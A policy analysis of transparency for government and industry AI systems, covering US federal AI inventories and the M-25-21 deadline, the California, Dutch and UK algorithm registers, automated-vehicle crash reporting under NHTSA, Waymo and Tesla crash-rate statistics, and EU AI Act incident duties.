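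### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact AI uses or end those uses. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared their answers with their published inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the nine safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
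| Labor | Said it had complied; listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed no completed independent review and unfinished monitoring |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no information about appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Removed the high-impact label from a records system; had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
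| Energy | Removed the label from two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory |
| Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no updated inventory |

The deadline had some effect. If the four systems the VA withdrew lacked safeguards, the rule worked as intended in those cases. NASA's case shows why publishing details is useful, because readers could see that its statement was more positive than its inventory.

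Before the deadline, none of the nine high-impact AI uses at the Justice Department's Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had a finished impact assessment, according to Hansen, a reporter at MeriTalk. Those systems match faces and other biometric data, translate languages and track vehicles. Other parts of the department also reported unfinished safeguards. The department may have completed some of this work by April, but it had not published an update showing this. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a think tank, said in FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* that it was extremely difficult to tell from the department's inventory "how good it is" or who oversees the testing.

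Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. It counted "in progress" as missing, which is reasonable for a system already in use. But the figure probably doesn't include the VA's April update. Agencies listed only 445 high-impact uses at any stage, so the VA's 90 entries are at least 20% of the deployed ones. If all 90 were complete, at most 80% of deployed high-impact uses could have gaps.

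M-25-21 has no provision for extending the deadline, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard if applying it would increase overall risk or interfere with critical operations. Agencies have to publish a summary of each waiver. FedScoop found only one, for the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Energy Department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it did not need the review.

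Under a separate exemption, an agency can run a pilot without the full set of safeguards if the pilot is small and short, the chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt out when possible, and the agency applies the safeguards where practicable. This is sensible, because a small pilot is often the best way to find out how well a system works. But agencies report the nine safeguard fields only for full deployments, so the public may learn very little about a pilot, even if it involves real decisions.

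### When a risky use stops being high-impact

An agency can also avoid the safeguards by deciding that a use is not high-impact. M-25-21 lists purposes that OMB presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and screening job applicants. An agency can overrule the presumption if it explains in writing why the use does not meet the definition of high-impact. Agencies did this for 110 uses in the 2025 inventory.

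The usual explanation is that the AI is not a "principal basis" for the decision. Under the Biden administration, the equivalent test was whether AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. In her Brookings analysis, Valerie Wirtschafter calls the new definition "extremely narrow". She matched more than 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of these, 175 kept their high-risk label, eight gained it, and 32 lost it, including FBI tools that help sort threats.

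Agencies also apply the test differently. ICE labelled a use not high-impact whenever the output was not the principal basis for a decision. CBP, in the same department, labelled similar uses high-impact while noting that the output was not the sole basis. Two Justice Department offices gave different labels to what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend and has been used in decisions about early release.

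Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether AI is the principal basis for a decision. Whether AI is part of the process is easier to tell. If staff read a risk score, look at the file and then follow the score 95% of the time, an error in the score will usually become an error in the decision, even though the score is officially only advice. An agency could measure how much staff rely on the AI by recording how often they depart from its recommendation, and publish the result with its reason for removing the label.

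Some of the relabelling is probably right. A general office assistant such as Copilot does not seem high-impact in every use, and the rules would become unworkable if every spreadsheet formula needed an appeals process. The practice also began before the new definition. DHS downgraded several immigration tools in its 2024 inventory, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*.

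Readers need the reasons to judge which changes were justified. When DHS later revised its 2025 inventory, a critic told FedScoop that the department had justified some downgrades from high-impact in writing but not others. The same critic welcomed the only upgrade, in which DHS labelled the airport security agency's Answer Engine tool high-impact and described its safeguards.

Other agencies still disagree about which AI uses count as high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably doesn't, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). But OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes pre-employment screening.

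The Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small companies, reported no high-impact uses. In September its inspector general found that it had left out a pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic loans, under a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir. The inspector general thought the pilot was high-impact, but the agency's managers disagreed, even though the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent. Even if the pilot qualified for the exemption from safeguards, the agency should have listed it, because OMB's guidance includes pilots. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including better processes for listing AI uses and identifying high-impact ones, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

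### What the auditors found missing

Readers of the inventory can see when a field is blank, but they can't tell when a whole entry is missing. Auditors can find both problems because they have access to internal documents and can interview staff. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Government Accountability Office examined the 2022 inventories of 20 agencies and found that 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Some agencies had left out required information, such as whether a system was still in development, and two had listed things that turned out not to be AI.

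Its 2026 review of the IRS suggests that such problems persist. In the agency's internal inventory, 62 entries had at least one quality problem. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth had no record of whether the system was active or what stage it had reached. If agencies struggle to complete these simple fields, they would probably find it even harder to report an error rate.

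The IRS had also left some systems out altogether. One was the AI that a contractor, ID.me, uses to verify taxpayers' identities, partly with biometric technology. Others help criminal investigators gather information online. Mistakes in these uses could be among the most harmful. The main cause of the omissions seems to have been confusion. Staff knew about the inventory but did not realise it covered AI supplied by contractors, and officials responsible for the ID.me contract did not know it involved AI.

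In another case, the inventory had one entry for three uses of the same IRS model. The IRS built the model to choose tax returns for research audits, and two other units now use it to choose returns that may break the rules. The agency thought one entry was enough because the goals were similar. The auditors wanted separate entries so that the IRS could weigh the risks and benefits of each use, and so that a combined error rate would not hide poor results for one group of taxpayers.

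Staff cuts made these problems harder to fix. The team that manages the IRS inventory lost more than three quarters of its staff in 2025 and stopped its quality reviews. It began accepting entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, because officials preferred a partial entry to none.

### A short form or a more useful one

That preference is the best argument for light reporting. Auditors and journalists can ask for a system's test results only if they know the system exists, and a one-line entry is enough for that. If every entry required an error rate, staff might decide that a borderline project was not really AI, or wait until next year to list it. OMB tells agencies to include a use when in doubt, and that instruction is easier to accept if an entry takes an hour rather than a month.

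The reaction to the April deadline supports this concern. Two agencies removed high-impact labels around the time the label began to carry duties. They may have been right, but adding more duties would give every agency another reason to avoid the label.

The numbers collected could also be poor. An agency could test its system on easy cases, define errors narrowly, and publish 99% accuracy. That figure could do more harm than a blank field if readers trusted it and stopped asking questions.

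But a short form has not produced complete inventories. The IRS and the Small Business Administration left out important systems even though nobody asked them for an error rate. Clearer instructions and a search of existing contracts would fill more of the gaps at the IRS than a shorter form would.

The burden would also be manageable if OMB asked for results only where mistakes matter most. That would cover 555 uses, made up of the 445 high-impact ones and the 110 that agencies reclassified. If experts checked 400 randomly chosen outputs from each, at 10 minutes per output, the work would take about 67 hours per system and 37,000 hours in total, or roughly 20 full-time staff for a year across the government. For an error rate of around 5%, a sample of 400 would give a margin of error of about two percentage points.

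This estimate is rough. Checking a medical scan could take much longer than 10 minutes, and some errors are only found months later. But many of the 555 systems are not in use yet, so they have no live outputs to check. Agencies should also already be doing some of this work under M-25-21. For medical devices, the VA could link to the evidence behind their regulatory clearance and focus on checking how the devices perform in its own hospitals.

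Including the reclassified uses would give agencies less reason to remove the label, because they would have to publish results either way. OMB could also allow "not measured" as an answer. This would keep the form short for an agency with no data, encourage it to list the system anyway, and show the public that the system has not been measured, which the current form leaves out. Agencies could make the numbers harder to manipulate by publishing the definition and sample size with each rate and saying who did the checking.

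OMB does not appear to have published instructions for the 2026 inventory, though it may have circulated some privately, as it did with the 2025 guidance. If it wanted to try out result fields before requiring them from every agency, it could start with the VA's 90 deployed high-impact uses. The VA has already filled in the nine safeguard fields for each, including whether it tested the system, so the next step would be to publish the test results.

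## Government algorithm registers in the UK, the Netherlands and California

The US federal inventory form has no field for test results. The UK government's equivalent has had a performance field since 2021, but a register can still fail to provide this information if agencies don't enter their systems, its definitions exclude those systems, or the entries omit results. California's first inventory of high-risk systems, published in January 2025, had no entries.

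### How California counted none

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 302* (2023), which became law in October, requires the state's Department of Technology to report every year on the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use or plan to use. An automated decision system issues a score, classification or recommendation that helps or replaces human judgement. It is high-risk if the decisions it informs or makes have a legal or similarly significant effect, including on housing, education, employment, credit, health care or criminal justice.

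The California Department of Technology asked 204 agencies about their systems, and none of the 198 that replied reported a high-risk system (*High-Risk Automated Decision System*, 2025).

At least two tools were obvious candidates for California's register. The corrections department uses a tool called COMPAS to score prisoners. The Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, had used fraud scores from the company Thomson Reuters. CalMatters (2025) reports that the department paused payments to 1.1 million people over Christmas and New Year in 2020 after using those scores, and that about 600,000 of the claims (about 55%) later proved legitimate.

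COMPAS was missing even though it fits the law's definition, since it produces a score that staff use in criminal justice decisions. The bigger problem was that nobody checked the agencies' answers. Jonathan Porat, chief technology officer of the California Department of Technology, told CalMatters that agencies had to interpret the law themselves and that his department did not know how, or whether, they used the tools they had bought. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions* refers agencies that need help interpreting the law to their own lawyers.

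Researchers Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson asked for the data behind the report and received a spreadsheet with the word "no" beside each agency, according to their CalMatters article *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use* (2026).

The California Department of Technology's second inventory, *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), came out in June 2026. It lists six systems in use, including COMPAS and the Thomson Reuters fraud tool. It also lists one system in development and one abandoned experiment. The legal definition had not changed. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the department attributed the new result to a more thorough evaluation of agencies' answers, including meetings with them.

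That explanation is incomplete, because the department describes interviewing only agencies that had already reported a high-risk system. The interviews could help remove entries that didn't belong, and six agencies withdrew seven systems after reassessing them. But the interviews couldn't uncover systems at agencies that had reported none. Publicity about the empty first report may have done more to raise the count.

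Some systems may still be missing. Copeland and Glaberson name one that has led to cuts in home care for disabled people, and another that predicts health risks among patients on Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance for low-income people.

### Systems nobody entered

Measuring how much a register leaves out requires a separate list to compare it with. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending and performance, compiled one in 2024. The Dutch government had created its public Algorithm Register after a childcare benefits scandal in which algorithms helped to wrongly identify thousands of people as potential fraudsters, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024).

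The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they were using or had used (*AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, 2024). They named 433, of which 120 were in regular use and 167 were experimental. Only 5% of the 433, or about 22, were in the Dutch algorithm register. Even if experiments and retired systems can reasonably be left out, the register covered at most about 18% of the systems in regular use (22 of 120).

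The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reports that government organisations had not weighed the benefits of more than half their AI systems against the risks. It also concludes that the government does not know whether many of its systems work as intended. NL Times (2024) reports that most of the remaining systems were performing as well as expected or better. This is mildly reassuring, but the result depends on what each organisation expected. For example, a fraud detector that is wrong half the time could meet expectations if its owners expected no better.

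The true number of systems was probably above 433, because the audit left out military and intelligence systems and employees' ad hoc use of tools such as ChatGPT. The figures are also two years old, so the register may now be more complete. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI, including by government bodies, as the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* explains. It would take another survey to establish how many of the remaining systems are in the register.

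The UK register also started slowly. Its entries follow the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government made mandatory for departments in February 2024. In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee published *Use of AI in Government*. The committee criticised slow progress on transparency and noted that relatively few records had appeared by January, according to Envirotec's *Significant challenges obstruct plans to use AI* (2025). Sarah Munby, the top official at the department responsible, had already told the committee that "there's more to do on transparency", Computer Weekly reported.

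The number of records then grew quickly. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous year. *Designing transparency for government AI* (2026) reports 125. The most recent count, from Tesseract Academy, is 136 records from 73 public bodies.

Ministers have given Parliament inconsistent counts of the records. One said in July 2025 that there were over 70 (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025), while another said "over 36" that November (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025, a separate answer with the same heading). The lower figure was probably out of date.

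The government had promised that by the end of 2025 departments would publish a record for every relevant tool they had identified as of March that year, and *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that they did. This is progress, but the promise covered only tools that departments had identified themselves, so a department that overlooked a tool could still meet the target. The promise also excluded departments' associated public bodies. An outside survey like the Dutch one would help show how many tools departments had missed.

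The UK has also used its spending controls to try to find systems missing from its register. Departments seeking approval for digital projects that the government rates as high-risk must explain how they will publish a record. According to *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), a department that answers "no" is not automatically refused approval but must give its reasons. Spending approval is a good time to ask because the people buying a system know it exists. The check will miss tools that departments already own or that staff build without new spending.

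Further improvements may take a while. In May 2026 the responsible department told the Public Accounts Committee that most of its deadlines for acting on the 2025 report had slipped from early 2026 to autumn or later, according to a summary of the committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

### Systems the definitions leave out

The UK's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) applies to government departments and to associated public bodies that provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public. These organisations must publish a record for any tool, in pilot or full use, that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with the public directly.

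GOV.UK Chat therefore needs a record, but civil servants' use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise meetings does not. The requirement doesn't cover councils, so they don't have to publish records for the AI tools that write social workers' case notes. The government recommends that councils use the standard anyway, and intends to extend the requirement to more of the public sector.

The policy looks at how an organisation uses a tool as well as what the tool is. Software that reads handwriting is out of scope when it digitises an archive, but in scope when it reads application forms, because people with unusual handwriting might be turned down. This approach is harder to apply to a general assistant such as Copilot, which an official could use to summarise both a meeting and a complaint from a member of the public. The complaint summary might need a record, but the department may never learn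 that the official used Copilot for it.

California's law doesn't cover local government, the courts, the Legislature, the University of California or most state boards. It covers only systems with a "simplified output" such as a score, so it may not cover a chatbot that drafts documents. KPBS points out that the 2026 inventory leaves out both Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees, and a version of ChatGPT for the state university system.

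It is less clear whether tax systems belong in the inventory. The California Department of Technology notes that tax is not among the six areas named in the law, but the law introduces those areas with the word "including", which suggests that they are examples. The inventory already has entries for unemployment insurance and cannabis packaging, which are not among the six either. If those belong, a tax system that affects what someone owes probably does too. The department could settle the question by stating in its instructions that such systems count.

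Even a clear definition may not be enough. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that Dutch organisations, like US agencies, had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk.

One remedy is to publish the reasons for leaving a system out. California did this for the seven withdrawn systems, and most of the reasons seem sound. The transport department, for example, explained that two of its systems inform broad research rather than decisions about individuals. But agencies gave no reasons for leaving out systems they had never reported as high-risk.

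California's inventory may also be temporary, because the reporting duty ends on 1 January 2029. A state bill would originally have extended the duty to 2032, but legislators replaced the bill's text with rules on connected cars (CalMatters, *SB 719*, 2026).

### Entries without results

A UK record has a short summary for the public and a longer section for specialists. The longer section covers who is responsible for the tool, how it affects decisions, how people can appeal, how often staff use it, what data it uses and what could go wrong. The "model performance" field was already compulsory in *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard v2.1* (2021).

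Each organisation chooses its own performance measures. The UK government's guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), suggests measures of accuracy, privacy or computing efficiency, so an organisation could apparently fill in the performance field by reporting only how fast its model runs.

The guidance includes a sample record for an imaginary council that uses an algorithm to allocate about 3,000 school places a year. Under model performance, the council says its supplier tests whether the model runs properly and meets its objectives. The council sets a minimum score for fairness between groups and links to graphs of the results. It also collects figures on how often staff override the algorithm and how many appeals succeed, but the sample doesn't include them. The sample also has no error rate, so an organisation that copied it closely wouldn't publish one.

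The scale of use, which is already on the form, could serve as the denominator for a correction rate. If the council reported that staff had corrected 90 of its 3,000 allocations, readers would know that at least 3% had needed correction. According to the guidance, writing a record takes about three to five hours once the information is available. Adding a number the council already collects would take a few minutes.

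California's entries have a similar gap. The table shows what the 2026 inventory contains about the accuracy of the six systems in use:

| System | Purpose | Information about accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Planning prisoners' rehabilitation | Independent researchers periodically validate it; no results |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Predicting whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release | The department and a university run the algorithm separately to check the output; no results |
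| Parole violation system | Recommending sanctions and whether to end parole | Staff test whether it gives the recommendation its rules require; no results |
| Proctorio | Flagging possible cheating in online exams | None |
| Turnitin | Flagging student work that AI may have written | Outside studies have found false positives, especially for non-native English writers; no rate |
| Thomson Reuters fraud tool | Ranking unemployment claims by risk of fraud | The department monitors false positives; no figures |

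Some of these checks do not measure the most important kind of error, which is a poor prediction. Running the Static Risk Assessment twice can confirm that the software calculates each score correctly, but to test the prediction, the corrections department would have to compare people's scores with their later arrests. People with the highest score can't join the state's community re-entry programmes and face closer supervision on parole. The department can't change an automated score, so anyone who wants to appeal one must ask the county that supplied their criminal record to correct the record.

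Agencies may already have more results than they published. The cannabis regulator tested its still-in-development packaging tool on hundreds of images and found "very comparable results" to those of its inspectors. It must at least have been able to count the disagreements, and that count would have been more useful than the description.

The law lists accuracy metrics among the safeguards that an entry "may include", so agencies have some discretion to omit them. But it also requires the inventory to describe the results of any research on how well a system works. For COMPAS, the corrections department cites a general report on prison assessment tools and leaves out the findings of its own validation studies. The technology department could ask for those findings without a change in the law.

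A bill introduced in 2026 would have gone further by requiring agencies to review a system's outputs, or a statistically valid sample of them, to ensure acceptable accuracy, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *SB 1248* (2026). LegiScan's *CA SB1248* (2026) shows that the bill passed two committees with no votes against it, but the Senate Appropriations Committee held it back on 14 May. As the Governmental Organization Committee describes it, the bill did not define acceptable accuracy or require agencies to publish their findings. It also dealt mainly with benefits, services and professional licences, so it might not have covered the prison systems.

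Cost is the obvious objection, since legislative staff estimated that an earlier proposal to assess the state's high-risk algorithms would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That estimate is hard to reconcile with an inventory of six systems. Reviewing 1,000 outputs from each system, at an hour per output, would take 6,000 hours, or a year's work for three or four full-time reviewers. Either the legislative staff had much more expensive assessments in mind, or they expected to find far more systems than agencies have reported.

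Copeland and Glaberson object to relying on transparency at all. They argue that a register takes the use of these systems for granted and builds a bureaucracy around them, which makes them harder to remove. This is a real risk, particularly when an entry lists safeguards but no results. But published results would make it easier to argue for removing a system. The strongest evidence against the unemployment fraud scores is the count of 600,000 legitimate claims, which a state analysis produced years before the tool appeared in the inventory.

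Independent audits can supply evidence that agencies leave out. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in detail for its *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). The system that helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive met every requirement. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data, a weakness that an agency is unlikely to disclose on a form. Auditors can't examine hundreds of systems a year in this much detail, but they could use a complete register to choose which ones to examine.

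## Incident reporting: automated vehicles and the EU AI Act

An incident report is a notice, often required by law, that a system caused or contributed to a specified harm. Companies with automated vehicles on US roads have had to file such reports since 2021, and the EU's AI Act will require them from companies that supply high-risk AI. These reports reveal failures that no headline metric includes. But neither set of rules requires companies to report how much their systems were used, so the reports can't be turned into an error rate without other data.

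### Which crashes US companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, sets the incident-reporting rules for automated vehicles in a standing order. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies only to the 106 companies NHTSA names, which include carmakers, software developers and fleet operators.

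The order covers driver assistance and automated driving systems. Driver assistance, known as Level 2, can steer, brake and accelerate, but a person must supervise it constantly. An automated driving system, the kind robotaxis use, does all the driving in at least some conditions. A company must report a crash on a public road if either kind of system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the end of the crash. A crash therefore still counts if the software handed control back to the driver just before impact.

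| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Other property damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Smaller damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
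| Smaller damage, if another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

The reporting period starts when the company learns of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, and the company can't delay its report to verify the facts. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that this forced them to keep staff available at weekends, although the agency often took several days to follow up. NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes that led only to a tow-away and of the most minor automated-driving crashes, duplicate reports from two companies about one crash, and monthly notices from companies with nothing to report. It estimates that the paperwork now takes 19,208 hours a year,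 down from 31,319.

Most of these cuts seem sensible, but two make the data harder to interpret. Fewer crashes now have to be reported, so a fall in reports after June 2025 doesn't show that the vehicles became safer. And when a company files nothing for a month, outsiders can no longer tell whether it had no crashes or failed to report one. NHTSA looks for missing reports by checking police records, news coverage and complaints.

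### What companies may withhold

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, with personal details removed. Companies can ask it to withhold the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the vehicle was in conditions it was designed for.

The written narrative in a crash report can change how a reader judges the crash's severity. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September 2026. The summary describes a collision with a fixed object in Dallas and a minor injury with hospitalisation. According to the narrative, the car drove over a pothole at about 29 miles an hour, and one of its two passengers later claimed to have sought medical care.

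Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from redacted records of deaths involving Tesla's driver assistance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has asked NHTSA to stop companies from redacting entire narratives. IIHS (2026) also points out that companies redact road names, which other federal crash databases include.

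### Why crash counts can't rank two fleets

The order does not require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drive. An invented example shows why this matters:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 60 | 12 |
| Miles driven | 30 million | 2 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 2 | 6 |

Fleet A has five times as many crashes, but Fleet B crashes three times as often per mile. If Fleet B had driven 12 million miles instead of 2 million, its rate would be 1 crash per million miles and it would be the safer fleet. Its 12 crash reports would be the same in both cases, so crash reports alone can't show which fleet is safer.

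IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examined 736 crashes that happened on public roads between 2021 and 2024 while the automation was on. The researchers judged that 159 were serious enough for a human driver to have reported them to the police. Of these, 89 involved robotaxis from Waymo, 50 from Cruise and 10 from Zoox. Only Waymo had published its driverless mileage, so the researchers could not tell whether Cruise's vehicles crashed more or less often than Waymo's.

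NHTSA warns that a company with more reported crashes may simply have more vehicles driving more miles. The carmakers' trade group, Auto Innovators, similarly complains that the data lack context. IIHS asked the agency to fix this by requiring companies to report monthly mileage for each location.

NHTSA declined in May 2026. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies, and notes that the agency can request mileage when it investigates. This is a reasonable defence of the order's original purpose. If a report shows that a car failed to brake for a child, investigators can look for the fault without knowing how far the fleet has driven.

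The agency also objected to the extra burden of reporting mileage. This objection is less convincing for robotaxi fleets, whose operators almost certainly know how far their cars have driven. NHTSA expects reports from 67 companies with automated driving systems. If each spent two hours a month on mileage, together they would spend about 1,600 hours a year, or 13% of the time that the 2025 amendment saved. The task would be harder for driver assistance, because private owners drive those cars and a manufacturer may not know when the system was on. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, when it could consider mileage again.

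### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, which shares an owner with Google, publishes both its mileage and its crash rates. Waymo (2026) announced its latest figures on 24 September. They cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
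|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from its reports to NHTSA, regardless of fault. It calculates human crash rates from police records and traffic estimates for passenger vehicles on similar roads, then weights those rates toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The weighting is necessary because risk varies so much by place. The human rate for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so two equally safe fleets could have very different crash rates if one drove mainly in Phoenix and the other in San Francisco.

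Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

The percentages imply that Waymo had only about three serious-injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's count runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, but even 8.8 would be 85% below the human figure. Waymo leaves a crash out of this category if it has not been able to obtain the police report, so the true number could be higher. If it were six, Waymo's rate would still be 90% lower.

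The independent IIHS study reached a similar conclusion with older data. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. But the reduction in all police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix and only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

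IIHS had to decide which minor crashes a reasonable person would report, and other researchers might choose differently. It also relied on Waymo's mileage and crash reports, so the two analyses could share some errors. Still, Waymo has published evidence missing from most of the AI rollouts in government and customer service: a defined error, a denominator, a measure of severity and a comparison group. Waymo also lists the NHTSA reports it counted, so others can repeat the calculation. A peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), applied the method to the first 56.7 million miles.

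### Criticism of Waymo's comparison

According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, and that the most catastrophic crashes are rare. The first objection limits where the results apply. Waymo replies that its crash rates for human drivers come from the same cities, which get no significant snow, so the comparison is fair for those cities. The comparison doesn't show how the cars would perform on icy rural roads.

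The second criticism is strongest for deaths, which Waymo groups with serious injuries. If human drivers had one fatal crash every 100 million miles, an equally dangerous fleet would average 2.7 in 271 million miles, but it would have a 7% chance of having none. Waymo answers that the number of events and the size of the difference matter statistically, not whether its mileage is close to that of all human drivers. That is right for injuries and airbag deployments, which are numerous, but it does not settle the question for deaths.

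Another objection is that the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Waymo responds that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are now, and that no public data separate out the mileage of sober drivers or taxi drivers. The average is the right comparison for a city that wants fewer injuries, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful professional driver would need a different comparison.

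Waymo also acknowledges that it can't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are usually higher late at night. The comparison understates its cars' advantage if they do more night driving than the average person, and overstates it if they do less.

*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. These miles belong in the injury rate's denominator because an empty car can still hit a pedestrian. But an empty car has no occupants to injure, so including these miles lowers the rate without any improvement in the driving. The airbag figure is less affected by this problem, and it shows the same 82% reduction.

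### Tesla's "zero notable incidents"

Tesla makes a much vaguer claim about its robotaxis. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports that the company's AI chief gave these figures on a July earnings call. The mileage provides a denominator, but "notable" is not one of NHTSA's categories, so readers can't tell which crashes Tesla left out.

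The distance is also too short to show whether the fleet is safer than average drivers. At the human injury-crash rate Waymo uses, average drivers would have about 1.4 injury crashes in 380,000 miles, with a 24% chance of having none. A fleet no safer than they are could therefore have had the same result. Waymo's total mileage is about 700 times as large.

Later news about Tesla had the opposite fault. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in the two months since the company launched a service with its new driverless car. The crash rate would be 8 per million miles if the cars had driven 1 million miles, but 0.8 if they had driven 10 million. Neither rate would be comparable with Waymo's 0.67, because that figure covers only crashes with injuries and companies must also report many crashes that hurt nobody.

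Tesla publishes more about Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the driver assistance in its customers' cars, which it promotes as having far fewer major collisions than human drivers. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) criticises Tesla's methods and argues that crashes are rising faster than miles. But Motorhead notes that city driving grew from 36% of the miles in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. City driving is harder, so the overall crash rate could have risen even if the software performed just as well on each type of road. Tesla's comparison with human drivers is fair only if it also accounts for road type. These cars have a person ready to correct mistakes, so their record is weak evidence about robotaxis.

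### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act covers a much wider range of technology than NHTSA's order. High-risk systems include stand-alone tools for purposes such as screening job applicants or assessing eligibility for public benefits, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The Act, as adopted in 2024, places four duties on their providers, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name:

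| Duty | What the provider must do | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | State the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use | The instructions, through the EU database, except for areas such as policing and migration |
| Monitoring | Collect and analyse data on performance for as long as the system is in use | No duty to publish the results |
| Registration | Enter most stand-alone systems in an EU database before release | Most entries, but not those for policing and migration |
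| Serious incidents | Report them to the national authority | No duty to publish the reports |

Public authorities that use stand-alone high-risk systems must also register. The accuracy duty requires more than the US federal inventory, which does not require test results. Monitoring should reveal whether a system performs worse in live use than in the provider's tests, but the public may never see the results.

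Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident once it has established that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

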